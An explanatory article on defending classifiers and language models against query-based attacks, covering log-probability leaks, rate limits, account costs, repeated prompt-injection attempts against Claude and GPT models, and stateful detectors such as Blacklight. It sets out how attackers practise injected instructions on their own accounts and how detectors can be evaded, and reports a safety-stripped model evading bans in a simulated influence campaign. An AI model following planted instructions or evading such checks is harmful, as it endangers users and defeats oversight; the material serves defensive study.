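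At most 52 queries recover two logits exactly under certain assumptions, including that the range of the logits is known and the model always picks the top token. Chen and Gong demonstrated this on open models and three widely used programs for running them. They also recovered the final layer of one small model from its token choices alone, up to the usual ambiguity. Subtracting the largest logit from all the logits before adding the logit bias removed this leak in their tests and left the model's choices unchanged. An operator can therefore prevent the leak and still offer logit bias, though older methods for finding the gaps between logits would still work.

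### What the providers return in late 2026

OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference page for its interface, still lists log-probabilities as an optional output, but OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to stop requesting them unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". That setting is available for GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so developers can't get log-probabilities from the last two.

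Even where OpenAI permits log-probabilities, developers have had trouble getting them. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user found that GPT-5.2 returned the log-probability of the chosen token but gave a server error when the user requested two or more alternatives.

Google introduced log-probabilities for Gemini on its Vertex AI service in July 2025. *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* (Dong, 2025) presented them as a way to see why the model chose one word over another. Developers later reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that the feature had stopped working overnight. On Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether this was a fault or a decision. The reply was that the change was intended and that 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities. It did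 not mention Gemini 4. Reports conflict on whether the older Gemini 2.5 models return log-probabilities.

Anthropic offers a version of its interface that accepts requests written for OpenAI's. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists the log-probability and logit-bias settings as "ignored".

None of these pages gives a reason for the restrictions. Providers may want to make adversarial inputs harder to find, but they may also want to stop competitors from using log-probabilities to copy their models. Log-probabilities may also be less informative for reasoning models, which can determine most of an answer before producing the first visible token. A missing score is therefore not necessarily a security measure.

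### Confidence in words

A classifier that returns only a label gives an attacker nothing else to work with, but a language model can also answer questions about its own judgement. In October 2025, Zhang and colleagues, who tested planted instructions on GPT-4o, found that an attacker can use a model's text answers alone in place of the missing confidence scores, often with results close to those of a search guided by log-probabilities.

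The tests covered open models from the Qwen and Llama families; GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini from OpenAI; and Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.7 and 4, and Claude Opus 4 from Anthropic. No model was tested against every type of attack.

These models are all more than a year old, and newer ones may resist the attack better. Some of the tested models already refused to give answers that would have helped the attacker. But within a model family, larger models tended to be more vulnerable, so operators can't expect the problem to disappear as models improve. The result is especially relevant to Claude, because its operator has never returned log-probabilities and might have counted on their absence as a defence.

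The researchers suggest training models to refuse to give answers that could guide an attack. That would be harder than removing log-probabilities from the interface, because people also have good reasons to ask a model how sure it is. A patient who asks whether a chatbot is certain about a drug interaction should get an answer. Withholding log-probabilities still removes the most precise and convenient signal, but an operator can't assume that this will stop an attacker's search.

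### What developers lose

When log-probabilities are unavailable, developers who use a language model as a classifier, like the marketplace's listing filter, lose the same things as users of any classifier without scores. *GPT-5.1/5.2*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, was started by a developer who had used log-probabilities as a simple measure of confidence in each label. The scores came back empty when the developer also required answers in a fixed data format, a common requirement for a classifier.

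Log-probabilities can also help detect errors. According to *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, one team used them to judge how far to trust answers that a model generated from retrieved documents. The team had to remove this check when it moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini.

Researchers use log-probabilities to evaluate what a model has learned. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it, so its logarithm is a sum:

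$$\ln P=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln p_t .$$

If a model assigns each token in a 50-token passage a probability of 90 per cent, the whole passage has a log-probability of −5.27, or a probability of about 0.5 per cent. That is very high for one exact sequence of 50 tokens and suggests that the model has memorised it. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) uses this calculation to test for copyrighted text. The test needs log-probabilities for text that the researcher supplies. OpenAI once returned these but had stopped by 2024, so outside auditors can't run the test directly on its closed models.

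Asking a model to state its confidence is a poor replacement for log-probabilities. When Zhang and colleagues asked a large Qwen model to rate its confidence from 1 to 100, it mostly answered 0, 5 or 95. They cite other studies in which stated confidence was sometimes better calibrated than log-probabilities, but the results depended on how the researchers worded the question.

A developer can instead ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. If the true probability is 80 per cent, the standard error after 20 answers is

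$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{20}}\approx 0.09,$$

or 9 percentage points, at 20 times the price of a single answer. Withholding log-probabilities may therefore cost an honest developer, who needs a reliable number for each answer, more than it costs an attacker, who only needs to know whether the last change helped.

### The case for keeping access

Finlayson and colleagues argue that the leak through the final layer is no reason for providers to restrict their interfaces. They see the leak as a way for customers to check which model they are getting. The space containing a model's logits works as a signature, since even two versions saved at different points in the same training run have largely separate spaces. In the toy example, the two gaps always have a ratio of 2 to 1, so if the marketplace received an answer with equal gaps, a different model must have produced it.

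The signature can also indicate what kind of change a provider has made:

| What the customer observes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The same outputs and the same space | No update |
| Different outputs in the same space | A new hidden prompt, or fine-tuning that left the final layer alone |
| A different space | Fine-tuning of the whole model |

A customer could use this to catch a provider that changes its model without notice. An auditor could catch a company that sells access to an open model as if it were proprietary, when the model's licence forbids commercial use. The test can't clear a company of this, because a little extra fine-tuning would change the signature.

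Finlayson and colleagues think the harm to providers is small, because a competitor who knows a model's hidden dimension still lacks the training data and most of the parameters. The worst consequence they identify is that methods of copying a model that require its full outputs become cheaper, by a factor of about 25 for gpt-3.5-turbo.

Their assessment leaves out the people a successful adversarial input could harm. Raising the success rate of planted instructions from 23.2 to 76.8 per cent does serious harm, mainly to users. However, if attackers can get much of the same benefit from text answers, withholding log-probabilities prevents less of that harm than it seemed to in 2024. The later finding therefore strengthens the argument for access to log-probabilities.

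Few customers would collect a full signature themselves. Finlayson and colleagues estimated the price for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo at about $500 with log-probabilities and $16,384 without. A simpler check is to send the same few prompts every week and compare the log-probabilities. This check can't identify the cause of a change and must allow for some variation, because OpenAI's service sometimes gave slightly different results for identical queries.

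This weekly check needs far fewer requests than a search for an adversarial input, so a provider could allow it by capping requests for log-probabilities instead of refusing them all. Google has used such a cap, but a developer reported in *Get logprobs at output token level* that they reached the daily limit after three calls.

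## Rate limits and the accounts they apply to

A provider that caps requests for log-probabilities can cap ordinary queries in the same way. A rate limit controls how fast an attacker can collect answers but doesn't make each answer less informative. The delay depends on how many queries the attacker needs to find an adversarial input and how many accounts they can get.

### Windows and buckets

The simplest rule is a fixed window, such as 100 uploads per account per day. If the count restarts at midnight, the seller with the pistol can upload 100 pictures just before midnight and another 100 just after. A sliding window, which counts the uploads of the past 24 hours, prevents this, but the operator has to store the time of every upload.

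A common alternative is the token bucket. Each account has a bucket that holds at most $b$ tokens and gains $r$ tokens a minute until it is full. (These tokens are permits and have nothing to do with the pieces of words that a language model writes.) Every query uses up one token, and the service refuses queries while the bucket is empty. If a bucket holds $m$ tokens and the account then makes no queries for $\Delta$ minutes, it will hold

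$$\min(b,\; m+r\Delta).$$

Suppose the marketplace gives each account a bucket of five tokens and adds one a minute.

| Time | Tokens in the bucket | Uploads attempted | Uploads accepted | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 9:01 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 9:04 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 9:20 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 0 |

Between 9:04 and 9:20 the account earns 16 tokens, but the bucket has room for only four, so nobody can save up tokens overnight.

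If each query uses one token from a bucket that holds $b$ tokens and refills at $r$ tokens per minute, an account can make at most $b+rt$ queries in any period of $t$ minutes. The size of the bucket hardly matters for a search that takes thousands of queries, but it can matter more than the refill rate for a short one. The label-only attack by Liu and colleagues needed 39 queries or fewer for half of its test photographs, so a bucket of 40 tokens would let an attacker finish any one of those without waiting.

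The marketplace can also set one limit for the whole service, but it has to leave room for honest sellers. If they upload 100,000 pictures on a normal day and the limit is 150,000, attackers can fit five searches of 10,000 queries each into the spare capacity. Once the limit is reached, the marketplace refuses honest sellers too, so someone could use up the limit just to disrupt the service. A service-wide limit is therefore more useful as an alarm than as a barrier. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends that operators log every breach of a limit and, where necessary, treat it as a security incident.

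### How long a search takes

If a search needs $Q$ queries and the attacker has $n$ accounts, each allowed $r$ queries per unit of time, the search takes about

$$T=\frac{Q}{r\,n}.$$

The OWASP AI Exchange gives the example of 10,000 queries at one a minute, which take 167 hours, or about seven days. Split across 100 accounts, the same queries take 1.7 hours. The table applies the formula to this example and to two attacks from earlier sections.

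| Queries needed | 1 account | 10 accounts | 100 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (OWASP example) | 167 hours | 17 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 1,752 (HopSkipJump) | 29 hours | 2.9 hours | 18 minutes |
| 180 (Liu and colleagues' attack) | 3 hours | 18 minutes | 2 minutes |

Beyond some point, extra accounts stop helping, because most searches use each answer to choose the next query. If the marketplace takes two seconds to answer, 10,000 queries in a row take at least 5.6 hours, however many accounts the attacker has. An attacker who works on several pictures at once can still use the extra accounts.

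The OWASP AI Exchange also lists typical query counts for different attacks. It estimates thousands of queries for an attacker who knows nothing about the model, about a tenth as many for one with full knowledge, and tens for an adversarial patch, a change confined to one small area of a picture. A transfer attack needs none. The first estimate looks out of date compared with an average of 180 queries. A limit chosen to slow down a search of 10,000 queries would barely delay the best current attacks on image classifiers.

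An operator can also use the formula to find the limit that would produce a given delay. To make a search of 180 queries last a week, the marketplace would have to limit each account to 26 uploads a day. If it expects the seller to have ten accounts, the limit falls to 2.6. A dealer who comes back from an auction with 40 antiques to list would exceed both limits on the first day.

### What a few more attempts are worth

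The seller's search builds up a perturbation step by step, so stopping it halfway may leave the seller with nothing. Attacks on language models, however, are often separate attempts, any of which might work. Gray Swan, a security company, measured how the success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 rises with the number of attempts. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for that model, Gray Swan chose attacks that had worked on several models from a competition in which thousands of experts refined them. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The attacker succeeded at least once in 33.6 per cent of cases with ten attempts, and in 63 per cent with 100.

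If every attempt had the same, independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be

$$1-(1-p)^k .$$

With $p=0.047$, the formula gives 38 per cent for ten attempts and 99 per cent for 100. The estimate is nearly right for ten attempts but far too high for 100.

The likeliest explanation is that some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Suppose that a share $s$ of the tasks is vulnerable, with a chance $q$ of success on each attempt, and that attacks on the rest never work. The success rate is then

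$$s\,\big[1-(1-q)^k\big].$$

With $s=0.63$ and $q=0.075$, the formula gives 4.7, 34 and 63 per cent, almost exactly the measured rates. Three measurements are too few to prove that the tasks divide this neatly, and the attack might succeed on some of the apparently safe ones on the thousandth attempt. But with any mixture of easy and hard tasks, the attack succeeds on the easy ones early, and later attempts go increasingly to tasks on which it has little chance.

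Attempts can also be so similar that whatever stops one also stops the next. If an assistant retains earlier messages, a failed attempt may make the next one harder. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a public challenge to email an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 and get it to reveal a secret file. When the first few emails in a batch were obvious attacks, the assistant was more likely to treat the later ones as attacks too, and Irarrázaval had to start giving it each email separately.

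For Opus 4.5, limiting an attacker to ten attempts instead of 100 would lower the success rate by about half, and allowing one attempt instead of ten would lower it by six-sevenths. A limit of 1,000 might do almost nothing, since the success rate seems to level off before 100 attempts. Limits on attempts are therefore most useful when they are very strict, but few services can impose such strict limits.

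### Newer models

Anthropic reports Claude Opus 5's results on a newer test, which has 1,130 attacks on 28 tasks. Anthropic helped to build the test with Gray Swan, the British and American government AI institutes and other developers. Its attacks and tasks differ from those in the Opus 4.5 test, so the results are not comparable. The last column shows the results that independent attempts would give.

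| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 15 independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

A single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely to succeed than 15 attempts on Opus 5. In this test, choosing Opus 5 therefore protected the user better than limiting attackers to one attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol may be even less resistant than the test showed, because Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards but tested its rivals' models through their public services, which may include some.

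These attacks were fixed in advance, but Anthropic also used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves its attacks by trial and error, and gave it 200 attempts at each task. When Opus 5 operated a computer through its screen with extended thinking (extra reasoning before it answers), 0.54 per cent of attempts succeeded. All of these successes were in one of the 14 tasks, where about 15 of the 200 attempts worked. Chance would have spread them over about nine tasks. A limit of ten attempts would still let the attacker succeed at that task more than half the time, and it would make no difference to the other 13, where none succeeded. In programming tasks, 0.56 per cent of attempts succeeded, and these successes were spread over 13 of the 40 tasks, compared with about 27 expected by chance. An operator with results like these would benefit more from repairing the weak tasks than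 from tightening the limit.

A good result against today's attackers may not last. Opus 4.5 with extended thinking resisted all of Shade's attempts in the earlier computer-use test, and Anthropic announced that it would develop stronger attacks. VentureBeat reports that attacks on the next model, Opus 4.6, succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time with one attempt and 78.6 per cent of the time within 200 attempts, or 57.1 per cent within 200 attempts with safeguards. Most of the increase is probably due to a stronger attacker, though the model may have become weaker. Even a limit of one attempt would leave a serious risk, because the attacker would still have a 17.8 per cent chance of success.

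Jailbreaks may need even fewer attempts. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested automated attacks on Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, using 7,826 harmful requests. The successful attacks were mostly those that rewrote the prompt after a refusal, and they tended to succeed within one or two rewrites. A rate limit that allows ordinary conversation also allows someone to rephrase a question twice.

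Real attackers usually have less information than Shade. Irarrázaval received more than 6,000 emails from over 2,000 people, and nobody got the secret. This would put the success rate below about 0.05 per cent if the attempts had been independent, but they were not, because by about the 500th email the assistant had recorded in its memory that the volume suggested a security exercise. It also had instructions not to reply, so most senders learned nothing from a failure. The experiment shows how poorly people do without feedback, but it is weak evidence about an attacker who gets an answer every time.

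### Practising on another account

A rate limit on the victim's account does not affect an attacker who practises on another account. Before planting an instruction in a web page, the attacker can open an account for the same agent that a company uses, build a similar task and try 100 wordings. The company's agent then reads only the wording that worked, so the 4.7 per cent success rate for a single strong attack on Opus 4.5 would understate the danger.

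Anthropic points out that an instruction in a public page or shared document can compromise any agent that processes it. If 1,000 agents read the page and each has a 0.2 per cent chance of following the instruction, two will follow it on average. The attacker has in effect made 1,000 attempts, but each agent's operator can count only one.

The system an attacker practises on is never quite the same as the victim's. The victim company may have given its agent private instructions, different tools or an extra filter, and Anthropic notes that real attackers usually don't know how their target is set up. Wording that works on the attacker's account may therefore fail on the victim's. These differences offer less protection when the victim's setup is more standard, and an unmodified consumer product has almost none.

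The most important rate limit is the one on the attacker's own account. The company that owns the agent has no control over that account, but the model's provider does, since it serves both the company and the attacker. The provider can slow the 100 trials and look for signs that someone is searching for an adversarial input. If the attacker runs the trials on an open model instead, nobody can limit them.

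### The price of another account

The time formula also shows what a rate limit costs an attacker in money. To finish within a time $T$, the attacker needs $n=Q/(rT)$ accounts. If each costs $a$, the bill for accounts is

$$a\,n=\frac{a\,Q}{r\,T}.$$

An attacker limited to one query a minute per account needs 100 accounts to make 10,000 queries in 1.7 hours. At a made-up price of 10 cents each, the accounts cost $10, and at $20 each they cost $2,000. Doubling the price of an account raises the attacker's bill as much as halving the limit does. But a lower limit restricts every honest user for as long as they use the service, whereas most honest users have to obtain an account only once.

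This cost estimate assumes that the operator doesn't suspend the attacker's accounts. The attacker can reuse active accounts to search for the next adversarial input, but has to pay to replace any that the operator flags and suspends.

To make extra accounts harder to open, the OWASP AI Exchange suggests multifactor authentication, CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to be easier for people than for programs), identity verification and other trust checks. These checks differ greatly in strength. An email address costs next to nothing, and solving a CAPTCHA takes a moment. A code sent by text message requires a phone number, which an attacker can rent. A passport check is much stronger. Each person has only one or two passports, so an attacker who wants 100 accounts has to find other people's or forge them. The operator can also apply a single limit to all accounts that share a payment card, phone number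 or device, so that five such accounts get no more queries than one.

Where users don't log in, the OWASP AI Exchange recommends estimating who they are from their internet address or device characteristics. Both methods are imprecise. Hundreds of pupils may share one school's internet address and use up each other's allowance, while an attacker can switch between many addresses.

AI may bring down the price of an account. In a simulated influence campaign, Anthropic had Claude Opus 5 run groups of social media accounts. The model had to find phone numbers and email addresses to open them, and the simulated platforms imposed bans and rate limits. A version without the usual training against harm scored a median of 23.5 out of 32 in one scenario and 26 in the other. The released version refused to take part. The test suggests that checks which work only by being tedious will weaken. It doesn't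 show what an account would cost, because the score covers the whole campaign and Anthropic judged that a real one would still need a lot of human direction.

An attacker can get around a per-account rate limit by opening more accounts, but can't avoid a charge for each query that way. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A query with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens therefore costs 2.8 cents, and 10,000 of them cost $280, whether they come from one account or 100. But if each new account comes with 50 free queries, an attacker can get 10,000 free queries by opening 200 accounts.

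Some attackers steal accounts by phishing or guessing passwords, and others already have legitimate access as employees or customers. The OWASP AI Exchange advises operators to account for both when estimating the remaining risk. A stolen account has already passed every identity check, and its real owner may be locked out when the thief reaches the limit.

### Tiers of trusted users

An operator can give higher limits to users it knows better. The OWASP AI Exchange describes a similar scheme for AI agents, in which new or unknown agents get fewer tools and closer logging until they have built up a good record. Trust declines after a period of inactivity, and an agent that changes its model or operator loses the trust it had earned. Our marketplace could do the same with sellers, allowing five uploads a day in the first month and 200 a day after a year without violations. An attacker would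 then have to wait or buy an old account, which would cost more than a new one. However, an attacker can still behave well for a year and then use the higher limit, and honest new sellers also have to start with the low limit.

Tiers can also determine which requests a model will answer. Anthropic offers one underlying model under two names. Fable 5.2 is open to everyone and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do beneficial work in these fields can apply for Mythos 5.2 through one of two verification programmes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version describes Mythos as having more permissive safeguards in these fields, with direct access only for vetted individuals and organisations.

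This arrangement lets an operator be stricter with the general public, because people with a good reason can apply for less restricted access. It disadvantages those who have a good reason but no approval. Anthropic deliberately gave Fable 5.1's safeguards a wide margin and acknowledges that they block some harmless requests. A student learning to defend a network may be refused just as a criminal would be, and may not belong to any organisation that could apply.

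Vetting also makes the approved accounts more attractive to steal. Someone who takes over a trusted account may get an answer to their first plain question, so a low rate limit hardly helps. With an ordinary account, they would still have to find a jailbreak, perhaps over hundreds of attempts. Trusted accounts therefore need stronger protection against theft than ordinary ones, such as a physical security key and access only from approved devices.

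### Honest users who reach the limit

Rate limits most obviously hurt heavy users. Most people selling an old bicycle on a marketplace will never notice a limit of 26 uploads a day, but an antiques dealer will, and the dealer may bring in far more revenue than the average seller. The marketplace could raise the limit for verified businesses, but it would then have to check them, and an attacker could register a business.

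AI agents are harder to rate-limit because they can make many calls for a single task. At one call a minute, an agent that makes 200 calls to compare insurance offers would take more than three hours, about as long as the label-only attack in the table. A provider can't tell the two apart by the number of calls alone. Irarrázaval's assistant lost its mail account for three days after thousands of incoming emails and rapid automated calls set off Google's fraud detection, although its owner had done nothing fraudulent.

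The OWASP AI Exchange recommends separate caps for agents on calls to the model, use of tools and steps in a task, with tighter caps for agents that read untrusted material. An agent that reaches a hard limit should stop cleanly and raise an alert, since a task that breaks off halfway could leave a customer with a flight booked but no hotel. Agents can't solve a puzzle or type in a code from a phone every time they connect, so they need digital credentials that show which person or company they act for. Operators can then count the usage of all a person's agents towards one limit. Otherwise, someone with 50 agents could get 50 allowances without creating false accounts.

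Identity checks exclude some people. A refugee may have no valid passport, and a teenager may have no payment card. Others, such as a dissident asking about censorship or an employee asking how to report a crime at work, have documents but also have good reasons not to show them. Anyone who hands over a passport has to trust the operator to keep the copy safe. The OWASP AI Exchange accepts that some models must stay open without a login because of their purpose, and that the law may sometimes forbid access control.

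One compromise is to give each anonymous visitor a small allowance, say ten queries a day, and to set a shared cap on all anonymous use. Ten queries a day is enough for many people, and it would make a search of 180 queries take 18 days for an attacker with one identity. The shared cap limits an attacker with many identities, but that attacker's queries also use up capacity needed by the refugee and the dissident, who can't avoid the cap by logging in.

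Some services shouldn't refuse queries at all. The OWASP AI Exchange lists emergency dispatch, medical triage, fraud checks with fixed time limits, and security systems that must examine all traffic on a network. Suppose a hospital uses a model to decide which emergency patients need a doctor first. It normally assesses six patients an hour, and the hospital sets a limit of 12. If a bus crash brings in 40 people within ten minutes, the limit would block the assessment of most of them, endangering patients to guard against an attack that may never happen. The hospital can instead restrict access to logged-in staff on its own network and set up alerts for unusual numbers of queries without blocking any.

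A system that watches a network for intruders can't limit queries by account. Its queries are the network traffic, including whatever the intruder sends, and it can't require a login first. If it skipped some of the traffic to stay under a limit, an attacker could flood it with harmless data and get the attack through unexamined.

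## Detecting a search from the similarity of its queries

A rate limit treats an antiques dealer's 40 uploads the same as 40 versions of one pistol photograph. An operator can usually tell the two apart by comparing the pictures. This method, called stateful detection, involves keeping a record of earlier queries and checking each new one against it. The first detectors caught nearly every attack their designers tried, but innocent users also send similar pictures, and attackers who knew about the detectors have often evaded them.

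### Near-copies of one picture

Each picture in a search may look harmless by itself, but the sequence looks odd because gradient estimates and label-only searches both use many slightly different versions of the pistol photograph. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2022) ran eight attacks on an ImageNet classifier and found that the distance between consecutive queries was, on average, 20 to 380 times smaller than the distance between two ordinary photographs.

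Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, used this to watch each account separately. For every new picture $x$, their detector finds the 50 most similar pictures $x_1,\dots,x_{50}$ that the same account has recently sent, and computes the average distance

$$\bar d(x)=\frac{1}{50}\sum_{j=1}^{50}\|E(x)-E(x_j)\|_2 .$$

$E$ is an encoder, a neural network that turns a picture into 256 numbers. The researchers trained it to produce nearly the same numbers for a picture and for a slightly rotated, shifted or brightened copy. A comparison of raw pixels would be easier to evade, because a small rotation changes almost all of them, and would require the operator to store whole pictures. If $\bar d(x)$ falls below a threshold, the operator closes the account, either at once or after a random number of further queries. The random delay prevents the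 attacker from telling which query triggered the closure. The researchers set the threshold to flag 0.1 per cent of ordinary pictures.

They tested the detector on small images against two label-only attacks that aimed for a particular wrong label. The Boundary Attack needed an average of 14,720 queries and triggered 288 detections. NES needed 325,200 and triggered 6,377. Both averaged about 51 queries per detection, so the detector caught each account almost as soon as it had 50 earlier pictures to compare.

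Both attacks still succeeded every time. The detector added the cost of 288 accounts, which is about $29 at a hypothetical price of 10 cents each and $5,760 at $20 each. Versions of NES that disguised their queries also triggered at least a hundred detections on average.

An attacker with enough accounts can continue despite being detected. In an example from Li, Shan and colleagues, an attacker who opened a new account after each detection got answers to 322 of 328 queries. The detector cannot flag an account that stops before its 50th query.

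### Blacklight

The obvious remedy is to compare each query with everybody's earlier queries. The per-account detector is too slow for that. With a million stored pictures, it took 12 seconds to check one small image, while the classifier itself took 50 milliseconds. Blacklight makes the comparison fast by reducing each picture to a short fingerprint, in five steps:

1. It coarsens the picture by dividing each colour value by 50 and rounding down, which removes most small changes. Before dividing, it adds a secret random amount to each value, so that outsiders can't predict where the rounding will change.
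2. It lays the values out in one long row and cuts the row into overlapping windows, each 50 values long for a photograph. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels yields 150,479 windows.
3. It applies a one-way hash function to each window. The same window always produces the same number, but nobody can easily work back from the number to the window.
4. It keeps the 50 highest numbers as the fingerprint. Since hashes look random, this amounts to a random sample of windows, but near-copies of a picture will yield nearly the same sample.
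5. It counts how many of the 50 numbers match those of each earlier picture. If more than 25 match any one picture, from any account, Blacklight flags the query and the operator refuses to answer it.

The table shows a toy version with eight grey values per picture, windows of three values, and fingerprints of three numbers. It leaves out the secret random amounts, and the hashes are made up. Two matching numbers are enough to trigger a flag.

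| Picture | Grey values | Coarsened | Fingerprint | Matches with the first picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pistol | 210, 212, 98, 90, 30, 33, 160, 165 | 4 4 1 1 0 0 3 3 | 88, 74, 63 | – |
| Pistol, slightly altered | 213, 209, 101, 88, 34, 31, 157, 168 | 4 4 2 1 0 0 3 3 | 91, 74, 63 | 2 |
| Hair dryer | 20, 60, 140, 150, 240, 180, 110, 70 | 0 1 2 3 4 3 2 1 | 95, 79, 68 | 0 |

The seller has altered all eight values of the pistol picture, but only the third crosses a multiple of 50. That changes three of the six windows but only one of the three numbers in the fingerprint, so Blacklight flags the picture.

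In tests on four image collections, Blacklight detected all eight attacks in every run. Detection took an average of 2 to 8 queries for seven of the attacks and 18 to 42 for the Boundary Attack. When Blacklight rejected the flagged queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Opening new accounts didn't help the attacker, because Blacklight ignores who sent a picture. Rejecting queries also harms honest users less than banning accounts would, since a false alarm loses them only one answer.

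The same idea worked for text, at least in a first test. Li, Shan and colleagues replaced the colour values with numbers representing words and tried three attacks on a film-review classifier. Blacklight flagged at least 99.7 per cent of attack queries, while flagging 0.49 per cent of innocent ones.

A fingerprint takes up 1,600 bytes, so a million queries need about 2 gigabytes. Our marketplace, with 100,000 uploads a day, would store 160 megabytes of fingerprints a day, and Facebook, with 300 million images a day, would store 480 gigabytes. Checking a small image took 4 to 8 milliseconds, regardless of how many fingerprints were stored.

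The operator has to empty the store periodically, perhaps daily, and a patient attacker can wait for that. Li, Shan and colleagues estimated that the fastest of their attacks would then take 1,092 days, which is close to prevention for most purposes. That attack normally needs about 1,200 queries, so the estimate implies roughly one useful answer a day. At that rate, the label-only attack by Liu and colleagues, which averages 180 queries, would take five or six months. It would take about five weeks for the easier half of its photographs, so the defence would only delay the attacker in those cases.

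*Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested Blacklight again, with attacks making up 1 per cent of the traffic. The table compares the share of attack queries that Blacklight flagged on ImageNet photographs in each study.

| Attack | Li, Shan and colleagues | Li, Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| NES | 99.4% | 98% |
| HopSkipJump | 98.7% | 95% |
| QEBA | 98.3% | 94% |
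| SurFree | 97.6% | 5% |
| Boundary Attack | 95.1% | 3% |

Li, Zhang and colleagues attribute the two low figures to Blacklight's threshold, which they consider too demanding for those attacks. A detection rate therefore seems to depend heavily on how the tester sets up the attack, even when the attacker doesn't try to hide.

### A ceiling on detection

An operator can lower the threshold to catch more attacks. When Li, Shan and colleagues reduced the number of matches required from 25 to 15 on small images, Blacklight detected 80 per cent of HopSkipJump attacks with unusually large perturbations, up from 55 per cent. False alarms rose from zero to 0.74 per cent of innocent queries.

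*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives a limit on what such adjustments can achieve. In the simplest version of its model, a picture is a single number. The detector rounds it to the nearest whole number and flags any query that rounds to the same number as an earlier one. Each ordinary picture $x$ usually lies close to its own whole number $p$. If $x$ is too far from $p$, it rounds to a neighbour's number and causes a false alarm, which happens with probability $\alpha^{fp}$.

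An attacker takes an ordinary picture and adds a random change $\delta$ with standard deviation $\beta$. The detector misses the new query if the original rounds to $p$ and the altered picture doesn't. The original rounds to $p$ with probability $1-\alpha^{fp}$. A picture exactly at $p$ is the hardest to push out of its range, and even there the change succeeds whenever $|\delta|>0.5$. The detection rate $\alpha^{det}$ therefore can't exceed

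$$1-P(|\delta|>0.5)\,(1-\alpha^{fp}), \qquad P(|\delta|>0.5)=2-2\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.5}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Spread of the attacker's changes, $\beta$ | Ceiling with 1% false alarms | Ceiling with 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 95.5% | 95.9% |
| 0.5 | 68.6% | 71.4% |
| 1 | 38.9% | 44.5% |

In this model, accepting ten times as many false alarms raises the ceiling by less than six percentage points, and the spread of the attacker's queries matters far more.

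The ceiling of 38.9 per cent applies to a single query, and a search consists of many. At that detection rate, the chance that ten independent queries all go unflagged is below 1 per cent, so an operator who acts on the first flag would soon notice the search. But if the operator only refuses to answer flagged queries, 61 per cent of all the queries would still be answered.

For pictures with many values and detectors that don't simply round, Hooda and colleagues obtain a bound equivalent to

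$$\alpha^{det}\le P\!\left(\|\delta\|\le \frac{K_U}{K_L}\cdot\frac{M}{1-\alpha^{fp}}\right).$$

$M$ is the average distance between two ordinary queries. $K_U$ and $K_L$ are the largest and smallest factors by which the detector's encoding stretches the distance between two pictures. If ordinary pictures are at least 20 times as far apart as attack queries, the upper bound is practically 100 per cent and hardly matters. It starts to matter when ordinary queries resemble each other, as pictures from a fixed camera do, or when the attacker spreads the queries out.

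In experiments by Hooda and colleagues, more widely spaced queries were harder to detect but gave the attacker a worse direction for the next step. An imperfect detector can therefore still slow an attack by forcing the attacker to use less informative queries.

### Patterns in the whole sequence

Some newer detectors look for more than pairs of similar pictures. One by Li, Zhang and colleagues links each query to the most similar earlier ones. A search then forms a tree, with a cluster of variations around one picture, a step to a better picture, and another cluster around that. Innocent queries mostly stay unlinked, as 84 per cent did in one test. Once a group contains more than 15 queries, the detector classifies it by its shape. It flagged an average of 96 per cent of attack queries and 0.04 per cent of innocent ones, after about 20 queries.

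*Mind the Gap* (2025) describes a detector that examines the changes from one query to the next. Suppose an attacker sends $x+\epsilon u_1$, $x+\epsilon u_2$, $x+\epsilon u_3$ and so on, where each $u_i$ is a random pattern. Successive changes are $\epsilon(u_2-u_1)$ and $\epsilon(u_3-u_2)$. Random patterns with thousands of values are almost exactly at right angles and equally long, so the cosine of the angle between the two changes is

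$$\frac{(u_2-u_1)\cdot(u_3-u_2)}{\|u_2-u_1\|\,\|u_3-u_2\|}\approx\frac{-\|u\|^2}{\sqrt2\,\|u\|\cdot\sqrt2\,\|u\|}=-\frac12 .$$

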